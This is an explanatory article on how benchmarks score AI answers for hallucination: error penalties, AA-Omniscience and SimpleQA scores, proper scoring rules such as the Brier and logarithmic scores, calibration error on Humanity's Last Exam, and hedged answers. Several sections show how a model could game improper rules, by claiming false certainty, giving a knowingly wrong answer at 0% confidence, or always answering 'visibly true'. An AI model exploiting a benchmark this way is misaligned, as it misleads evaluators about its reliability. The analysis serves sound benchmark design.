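| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
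| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 moves from last place to second when the penalty rises from 0 to 1, though Kalai and colleagues warn that they ran every model on its default settings and did not design the experiment to compare them. The check lowers all four models' scores at L = 0 and raises them all at L = 1. With the check, GPT-5 loses 7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids about 30 wrong ones, so its score improves once L is above roughly 0.23. Gemini 3 Pro loses 10 correct answers and avoids about 19 wrong ones, so L must be above about 0.5. A developer would therefore have reason to use the check on Gemini 3 Pro only if they thought a wrong answer did at least half as much harm as a right one did good, while for GPT-5 about a quarter as much would be enough.

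### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's makers did think about penalties. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues recount in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Wei and colleagues suggested averaging scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and some negative number for an error. But they also reported an F-score, which needs no decision about L, and the makers of SimpleQA Verified, the revised test, kept it. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and A is the coverage, this simplifies to

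F = 2c/(1 + A).

If a model answers one more question with probability p of being right, c rises by p on average and A rises by 1, in units of one question. This raises F when p is greater than F/2, so the F-score has a hidden confidence threshold equal to half the model's own score. GPT-5-mini has an F-score of about 23%, so it gains from any answer with more than about a 12% chance of being right. A model with an F-score of 80% gains only above 40%. The threshold can never exceed 50%, so the F-score is always more lenient than L = 1, and it is most lenient towards the models with the lowest scores.

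It rightly ranks GPT-5-mini above o4-mini (23% against 21%) and gives a model that always abstains the lowest possible score. But a hospital that wants answers only when they are 90% likely to be right can't use it to choose a model.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, chose a fixed penalty for its AA-Omniscience benchmark, the penalised index that Ravikumar described. Jackson and colleagues at the company used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including tax, public policy and Python libraries. They tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Models must answer from memory, without search or other tools.

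The prompt instructs models to give just the answer, or to admit that they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't specify how much better, so a model can't work out from it how confident it should be before answering. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

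The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

This is an error penalty of L = 1, with a threshold of 50%. A partly correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

The table shows four of the 36 models in the first results, from November 2025. Only the first index is a published figure. The other indexes and all the shares of wrong answers are approximations calculated from the published accuracies and hallucination rates.

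| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus came first despite answering slightly fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 and GPT-5, because it gave fewer wrong answers. More surprisingly, GPT-5 came last, just below Claude 4.5 Haiku, although it got more than twice as many questions right. That order depends on L. If a wrong answer is considered only half as bad as a right answer is good, and so loses half a point, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.8.

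Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company launched a revised set of 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it dropped the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, and it corrected or added others. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Two lower effort settings of the same model come next, with scores of 65 and 64.

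The difference between 79 and 67 means that the leader answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its score would be about 31 at L = 4 and about −29 at L = 9. So on these questions, which the company picks for their difficulty, someone who needs answers to be 90% reliable would do better with no answers than with all the answers the best model currently gives. The model might well abstain more if it were told that errors carried such a heavy penalty.

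### An 86% hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 can't have given false answers 86% of the time, because 57% of its answers were right.

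The 86% refers only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43%), which gives an index of about 20. On the remaining 6% or so, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. Excluding partly correct answers, about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong (37 out of 94).

Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* made a mistake of this kind. It reported 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57. The correct figure is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65.

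The hallucination rate measures how often a model says something false when it fails to give the right answer. That is useful, but it can't predict how often a user will see a false answer. A model that gets 99 out of 100 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that gets 10 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 50, has a rate of 44%.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model at the top of the leaderboard improves. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and the other 9 are abstentions or partly correct, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. If it learned one more fact and turned an abstention into a correct answer, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, without any new mistakes.

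The hallucination rate also affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. In this example, the extra correct answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy and takes away about 0.14 for hallucination, so the model's overall score falls slightly. The Omniscience Index would have been a better choice for the overall ranking, because a correct answer always raises it. Still, a prominent general leaderboard now gives some credit for not making things up, which Kalai and colleagues found almost nowhere in June 2025.

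### A model that never answers

A model that abstained from every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch, ahead of GPT-5. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. But a model that answered nothing would still score 0, and it would still beat any model that was right on less than a third of its attempts, compared with less than half under the current penalty.

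Zero is arguably the right score for a model that never answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, someone who asks only questions like these is better off with no answers than with a model that is usually wrong. But the ranking doesn't show which models are most useful in general, because people also ask plenty of easy questions, and a model that never answers is no help with those.

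Publishing accuracy and coverage next to the penalised score makes the silent model easy to spot, since both would be 0%. They matter even more next to the hallucination rate than next to the index, because a model can get an excellent hallucination rate while knowing very little. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. In the current standings, LFM3-1.7B is third lowest, at 8%. Models this small can't store many facts. They may be honest about what they don't know, but someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone wouldn't find out how rarely they can help.

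### Retrieval products at L = 4

Many companies sell systems that search a collection of documents before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three of these products with a penalty of L = 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each question in SimpleQA Verified, and asked every question three times. Three language models from different companies graded the answers by majority vote, with the name of the product hidden. The products were not given the scoring rule, so the scores describe how they normally behave.

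For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues kept these questions to test whether a product would reply that its documents were no help. A product lost 4 points for any answer to one of them, even a true one.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
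| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 with no documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

Having documents made by far the biggest difference. Of the three products, Gemini gave the most correct answers, but OpenAI's product scored highest at every penalty tested, from 1 to 9. Its lead over Gemini at L = 4 narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be chance.

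At L = 9, CustomGPT.ai overtook Gemini, by 0.645 to 0.588. This happened because of do Rosario and colleagues' rule about the 18 questions, although they attribute it to a stricter confidence requirement. Gemini gave 33 true answers to those questions over the three rounds, and CustomGPT.ai gave 6. If these counted as correct, Gemini would stay ahead at L = 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67. It would also beat OpenAI's product at L = 1 and be almost level with it at L = 2. A buyer who cares only whether answers are true therefore has reason for some caution about the published order, which is better suited to a buyer who needs every answer to come from the company's own documents.

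The authors disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and they published their data so that others can recalculate the results. Their own product came last of the three at L = 4. The comparison had another flaw that probably worked against it. The other two products received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer, but CustomGPT.ai did not, because of a platform limitation.

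CustomGPT.ai is also a good example of the timid exam candidate. It abstained 289 times, in nearly 10% of all its replies, on questions whose answers were in the documents, usually because its search had found nothing. At L = 4, each of these abstentions lowered its expected score if it had a better than 80% chance of answering correctly. Without search results, its chance may have been lower, but the score is the same in either case.

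### Who should choose L?

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking. To choose a penalty, one has to compare the harm from a wrong answer with the benefit from a right one, both relative to "I don't know". If a right answer saves a librarian ten minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes half an hour, the penalty L is 3.

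The right penalty varies a great deal with the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Even for the elevator, overstating the limit is much more dangerous than understating it, but a single L penalizes both errors equally. The penalty should also depend on whether anyone will check the answer. A programmer who runs the code at once loses little if it fails. In its 2025 announcement of *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts that might not work can be useful in coding, but insists that models should never make up facts.

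The people affected by errors, or the organisation accountable for those errors, are therefore in the best position to set L. A hospital can estimate how much harm a wrong dose would do, but the maker of a general benchmark can't do the same, because the same question might come from a nurse or from someone writing a quiz. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they have an interest in choosing a penalty that ranks their own model first, and the examples above show that such a penalty often exists.

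L = 1 is becoming a common default. Anthropic used it for a "net score" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Kalai and colleagues think it is arguably better than no penalty, though a 50% threshold won't suit every use. Some tests are much harsher. Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark of legal work gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. That seems reasonable for a court filing, though not for a quiz, because one invented case can discredit the whole filing.

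Benchmark makers can avoid most of the argument over the penalty by publishing the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions. Anyone can then multiply the share of wrong answers by their own L and subtract the result from the share of correct ones, as with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini above. This requires no further testing and works for old results too. However, it assumes that the model's behaviour is fixed. A model that answers half the questions under an ordinary prompt might answer far fewer if the prompt said that an error would lose 9 points, and only a new test at that penalty can show whether it would.

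## Which scores make it best to state one's true confidence?

An error penalty takes into account only whether a model answers, not how sure it is. At L = 4, models that are 81% and 99% sure should both answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. If every answer came with a stated probability, a hospital could discard answers below 90%, a quiz writer could keep nearly all the answers, and nobody would have to agree on L beforehand. But a model could exaggerate its confidence, so the scoring rule has to ensure that exaggerating lowers its expected score.

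Let q be the confidence that the model states and p its actual probability of being correct. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule turns q and y into points. The rule is proper if, whatever p is, the expected score is highest when q = p. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a lower expected score. (Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, count penalties instead of points, so their definition asks for the lowest expected value. Only the sign differs.)

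Once the model has written a name, that name is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues argue that p can still lie between 0 and 1, because a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain which it is.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The oldest well-known proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), because he wanted a way of checking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they thought. The penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, (q − y)². A right answer at 70% loses 0.09 points and a wrong answer at 70% loses 0.49. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles these figures.)

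To prove that the rule is proper, weight the two possible penalties by their probabilities:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's stated confidence q affects only the (q − p)² term of the expected penalty, not p(1 − p). That term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the smallest expected penalty, and a misstatement adds the square of its size.

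I. J. Good suggested the logarithmic score in *Rational Decisions* (1952), where he discussed how to pay experts so that they earn the most by giving honest probabilities. If someone states confidence q, the score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it is never positive. If their true confidence is p, they expect a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expected score, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest.

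The table shows the expected points for a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 100% | −0.30 | Minus infinity |

Stating 70% gets the best expected score under both rules, but they treat extreme claims very differently. Under the Brier score, a model that is 92% sure but claims certainty loses on average only 0.0064 points compared with stating 92%. Under the logarithmic score, a single wrong answer at 100% confidence carries an infinite penalty, which no number of good answers can offset. A hospital may want that, but it makes a benchmark average very sensitive to a single error in the answer key.

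There are infinitely many other proper rules, and Leonard Savage explained how to construct them in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971). Under the Brier score, an honest model's expected score plotted against p is the curve −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle. If the model states a fixed confidence q whatever the value of p, its expected score is a straight line that touches the curve at p = q. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere else, so a model that misstates its confidence has a lower expected score than an honest one. Any curve that bends upwards yields a proper rule in the same way. Gneiting and Raftery extended this to forecasts of almost any kind, including forecasts of quantities such as temperature, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007).

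These proofs assume that the model has a definite p to report. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They sampled several replies to the same question from a small Llama model trained to state its confidence, and replies that gave the same answer often came with different confidences. The Brier score penalizes this inconsistency. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and the model states 60% half the time and 100% the other half, it scores 0.04 points worse on average than if it always stated 80%, even though its average confidence is still 80%.

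### A rule that rewards exaggeration

A simpler rule encourages models to overstate their confidence. It scores a right answer by its stated confidence, q, and a wrong answer as zero. If the model's true confidence is p, its expected score is pq, which rises with q as long as p is above zero, so claiming 100% is always best. A model that is 5% sure scores 0.0025 points on average if it is honest and 0.05 if it claims certainty.

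Adding the stated confidence q for a right answer and subtracting it for a wrong one still rewards misstating confidence. If a model's true confidence is p, its expected score is pq − (1 − p)q = q(2p − 1), so a model that is 51% sure does best to claim 100%, and one that is 49% sure does best to claim 0%. Penalising the absolute difference between q and the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) has the same flaw. The Brier score squares this difference, which makes it proper, meaning that a model does best by stating its true confidence.

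A recent benchmark uses a rule of the improper kind. Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, tested nine models that can read images on whether something is visible in a photograph, for example whether the number on a door is clear enough to read. The model answers that the claim is visibly true or visibly false, or abstains, and states its confidence. One of the benchmark's main measures, "confidence-aware accuracy with abstention", gives these points:

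- a right answer earns the stated confidence
- a wrong answer earns 0, whatever the confidence
- an abstention earns 0.25.

A model that states its true confidence p earns p² points on average by answering, so it should abstain when p is below 50%. A model that always states 100% confidence earns p on average, so it should abstain only when p is below 25%. But every question that counts towards the main score has "true" or "false" as its gold answer, so the likelier of the two always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A coin flip stated with 100% confidence earns 0.5 points on average, twice as much as abstaining. Two thirds of these questions have the answer "visibly true", so a model that always gave that answer with 100% confidence would score 0.667 without looking at the photographs.

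The rule also distorts comparisons between models even when no one is trying to exploit it. If two models answer every question and each get 80% right, one that always states 80% confidence scores 0.64, while one that always states 99% scores 0.79.

Tripathi also reports a measure of whether a model's more confident answers are more often right, and it counts towards the overall score. A model that always claimed 100% would do badly on it. But the measure uses only the order of the confidences, so a model could squeeze them all between 99% and 100%, keep their order, and do well on both.

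### All the penalties at once

The Brier score is closely connected to the error penalties of the previous section. Multiplying all the points under a penalty with threshold t by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, without changing when it is best to answer. At t = 80%, for instance, a right answer earns 0.2 and a wrong one loses 0.8, so a wrong answer still loses four times as much as a right one earns.

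Now imagine a crowd of users with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each relies on the model's answer only if the stated confidence q is above their own threshold, and otherwise treats the reply as an abstention. A user who relies on the answer gets y − t points, which is 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. The average over the whole crowd is the integral of y − t from t = 0 to t = q:

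qy − q²/2.

Doubling this gives 2qy − q². Since y² = y when y is 0 or 1, that is the same as

y − (q − y)².

So the average over all thresholds, doubled, is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 92% | 0.99 | −0.85 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

The top row is an abstention, and the bottom row is the L = 1 rule that Artificial Analysis uses for its Omniscience Index. The index therefore scores every answer a model gives as if the model were completely certain of it.

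The crowd also helps explain why exaggerating confidence lowers a model's expected score. Suppose a model is 60% sure and claims 90%. Users with thresholds between 60% and 90% now rely on an answer that isn't reliable enough for them, and each loses t − 0.6 points on average. Adding up these losses and doubling the total gives 0.3², or 0.09, the same as the extra Brier penalty. If the model claims 30% instead, users with thresholds between 30% and 60% ignore an answer that would have helped them, and the loss is again 0.09.

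Mark Schervish proved a general version in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of threshold scores like these. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%, so it penalizes false certainty heavily. An error penalty such as L = 4 puts all the weight on one threshold. It is still proper, because a model that states its true confidence answers exactly when it should. It isn't strictly proper, because stating 81% or 99% confidence earns the same score.

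Choosing the Brier score therefore means taking a position on how bad errors are. It gives half its weight to thresholds below 50%, where a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right answer gains, and only a tenth to thresholds above 90%. A hospital that would never use an answer with less than 90% confidence could put all the weight above that point. The resulting score would still be proper, but it would not distinguish 30% confidence from 60%, a difference that doesn't affect the hospital's decisions.

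### When the model also picks the answer

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains, a language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, and the proof for the Brier score doesn't cover that choice. If a model honestly states its confidence p, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 1 or 0. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

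Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that the old chair still runs the port authority and a 30% chance that the deputy has taken over. It could also give an absurd answer, such as Napoleon. The table shows its expected points if it states its confidence honestly.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier plus one point if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old chair | 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
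| The deputy | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Napoleon | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the Brier score alone, Napoleon is the best answer and the old chair is the worst. Tripathi gave wrong answers zero points so that "low-confidence wrong answers" could not score well, but this also rewarded exaggerated confidence.

Adding a point for correctness solves both problems. The expected score of an honest model becomes

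p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the model should give its likeliest answer. Stating that answer's true probability is still best, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. Damani and colleagues prove both properties for this score, which they use as a reward in training. It is also the score that came out of averaging over all thresholds.

One point is the smallest bonus that works. With a bonus of half a point, the expected score would be p² − p/2, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model whose best answer had a 40% chance of being right would score −0.04 points on average by giving it and 0 by naming Napoleon.

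If the benchmark adopted Tripathi's rule, giving 2q − q² points for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, an honest model's expected score would still be p², but exaggerating confidence would no longer raise a model's expected score. An abstention could still score 0.25 points.

The same repair doesn't work for the logarithmic score. With one point for correctness, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

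This is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 65%. At 50%, it is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0, so a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score higher on average by naming Napoleon. A larger bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With five points for a correct answer, the problem still affects answers with less than about a 1.8% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit, and show that a version of their result holds for proper scores that do have one. Allowing only confidences from 1% to 99% would set such a limit, and a bonus of about 4.6 points would then remove the problem.

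The problem also arises when the model isn't asked to state its confidence as a number. Yu and colleagues treat agreement between several sampled answers as a sign of confidence. Their calibration reward gives a right answer credit for agreeing with the other samples and a wrong answer credit for disagreeing with them. Eight different wrong answers to the same question would therefore all get the full reward. They prove that this reward alone does not favour correct answers when accuracy is low, and they too add a reward for correctness.

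The repaired score shares a weakness with binary grading. Abstaining is never better than answering, since p² is never negative. But the incentive to guess blindly is much smaller. Guessing a random birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average under binary grading, and about 1/133,000 here if the model states its true confidence. Kalai and colleagues think it may still be better to withhold very doubtful answers, particularly from people who disregard low-confidence warnings. A small reward for abstaining would achieve that. If abstaining earned 0.04 points, an honest model would answer only when it was more than 20% sure.

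### Why calibration error is not enough

Researchers often report calibration error instead of a proper score. To compute it, they sort answers into groups by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and combine the gaps. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps, averages them, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

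Kalai and colleagues give two examples to show that neither number measures hallucination. The model mentioned earlier, which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but also always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%.

The Brier score alone matches calibration error on both models. The repaired score gives both models zero, the same as a model that never answers. This is sensible for users who act on the stated confidence, because they would ignore every answer from either model. Someone who read only the answers would find one model useless and the other always right.

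A model can also have a low calibration error without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. She even meets the strict definition that Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, which requires that for every forecast probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days with that forecast.

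Worse, calibration error can reward a model for misstating its confidence. Suppose a model has given ten answers at 80% confidence and only six were right. It then gets ten questions whose answers it knows for certain. If it honestly states 100% for these, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points on the first ten answers and matches it on the other ten, so its expected calibration error is 10 points. If it states 80% instead, 16 of its 20 answers at 80% are right and the error falls to zero, because its underconfidence on the new answers cancels its earlier overconfidence. The same misstatement raises its total Brier penalty from 2.8 to 3.2, because the Brier score is calculated separately for each answer.

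Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score shows what calibration error leaves out. If a is the model's overall accuracy, then

Brier penalty = (RMS calibration error)² − resolution + a(1 − a).

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the confidence groups. The forecaster who always says 30% has a resolution of zero. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has no calibration error, but its Brier penalty is 0.25. If it gave 100% confidence to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones, its calibration error would still be zero, and its penalty would fall to zero.

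Models may be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than their stated confidence shows. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort the task took, their own ability and four other things from 1 to 10. Another rating usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the easier tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. These gaps are somewhat inflated because the best of several ratings was picked after seeing the results. But effort came out ahead often enough to suggest that a model could improve its stated confidence by taking such ratings into account, and a proper score would reward that improvement.

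### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, include each model's RMS calibration error as well as its accuracy. The model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report errors of 89% for GPT-4o, 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-5. GPT-4o got only 2.7% of the questions right, so its 89% error means it was typically about 90% sure of answers that were nearly all wrong.

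Some of this overconfidence comes from how the makers chose the questions. They kept a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that is 80% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If the makers discard those 800, the model is still 80% sure of its answers to the other 200, which are all wrong, so its calibration error is about 80%. The makers filtered the questions using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so these models' errors of 83% to 89% exaggerate how overconfident they are on ordinary questions. GPT-5 came later and wasn't used in the filtering, so its 50% error is better evidence, though new models often fail on the same questions as old ones. A good model should also be less confident on questions that look this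 hard.

Wrong gold answers also add to the calibration error. In an audit of 200 questions, the Center for AI Safety and its partners estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. If that many gold answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15%.

The grading instructions also treat a missing confidence as 100% and a reply without a final answer as incorrect. An "I don't know" without a number therefore counts as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. A model can avoid this by adding "0%", but the default is a strange way to treat the most cautious reply.

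Despite these flaws, calibration error can distinguish models with similar accuracy. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the second- and third-place models have nearly the same accuracy (46.50% and 46.44%), but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. A user could therefore rely much more on the second-place model's stated confidence.

The published figures are almost enough to work out the repaired score. Subtracting Murphy's expression for the Brier penalty from the accuracy a gives

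average score = a² − (RMS calibration error)² + resolution.

The leaderboard doesn't publish resolution, but resolution must lie between 0 and a(1 − a). The following figures are approximate because each group contains answers with slightly different confidences.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Score without resolution | Most that resolution could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | −0.79 | 0.03 |
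| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | −0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Third place, Scale Labs | 46.4% | 51% | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Second place, Scale Labs | 46.5% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| First place, Scale Labs | 54.8% | 39% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Under Brier scoring, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored lower than a model that never answered, and GPT-5 could at best have roughly matched it. Before resolution is counted, the second-place model is slightly ahead of the leader, despite answering 8 fewer questions in every 100 correctly. The leader would need a resolution about 0.03 higher than the second-place model's to stay in front. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy but also calls calibration error an important metric. Publishing the average Brier penalty would combine the two properly, and it would require no new testing because the models already give a confidence with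 every answer.

### Two ways of being 92% sure

A proper score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Suppose two models wrongly name the former chair of the port authority as the current one, each with 92% confidence. One relies on official records up to March 2026 and the other on a web page from 2019. Both lose 0.85 points under the repaired score, as does a model that invents a name and states 92% confidence. A model that invents a name but states 5% confidence loses only 0.0025 points. So on a single question, even a well-founded mistake can lose far more points than a wild guess honestly given low confidence.

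Over many questions, relying on weak evidence usually lowers a model's score. A model that states 92% confidence and is right 92% of the time earns about 85 points per 100 questions. If pages from 2019 are right only half the time, a model that relies on them and states 92% earns about 7. It would earn 25 if it stated 50%.

But bad evidence lowers the score only when it makes the answers less accurate or the stated confidence wrong. Suppose a model always names the board member who comes first alphabetically, states 70% confidence, and happens to be right for 70% of the authorities in the test. It gets the same score as a model that read each board's minutes, found them ambiguous, stated 70% confidence, and was right equally often.

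A proper score makes honesty the best strategy given what a model believes, but it can't make those beliefs reasonable. If a model is 95% sure of a common misconception, stating 95% gives it the highest expected score by its own estimate. It will lose 0.90 points each time, whether the misconception came from one joke website or from every reference book in its training data.

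## How should hedged and partly right answers be scored?

A proper scoring rule needs a number, but most replies express doubt in words or by being vague. If asked what year a bridge opened, an unsure model might hedge (mark its answer as uncertain) by saying "probably 1987". It might also say "in the late 1980s", or write a paragraph in which one claim out of five is doubtful. Most graders have only three grades for all of these. The table shows how a grader following Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA instructions would most likely treat some short replies.

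| Reply | If the gold answer is 1987 | If the gold answer is 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| "1987" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "Probably 1987" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "In the late 1980s" | Not attempted | Incorrect |
| "Either 1987 or 1988" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The word "probably" doesn't change the score, because the instructions allow hedging around a right answer and count a hedged wrong answer as incorrect. The vague reply counts as not attempted if it is true, because it doesn't contain the gold answer, and as incorrect if it is false. With any error penalty, a vague answer can lose points but never gain them, so a model would do better not to answer.

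Adding a doubtful claim to a right answer can also make the reply incorrect. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the question is which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match. A reply is incorrect if it names the right player but adds that another may have scored too, even if the writer says they aren't sure. Admitting a gap sometimes helps. When the question is what Barack Obama's children are called, "Malia" is incorrect, but a reply counts as not attempted if it names Malia and the writer admits to being unsure about the other child.

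### A price for hedging

One solution is to give hedged answers their own points:

| Reply | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 1 | −1 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, a flat answer earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and a hedged answer earns 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2. Hedging therefore beats abstaining when p is above 0.2, and a flat answer beats hedging when p is above 0.8, so hedging is best between 0.2 and 0.8.

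| Probability of being right | Flat | Hedged | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 92% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0 |

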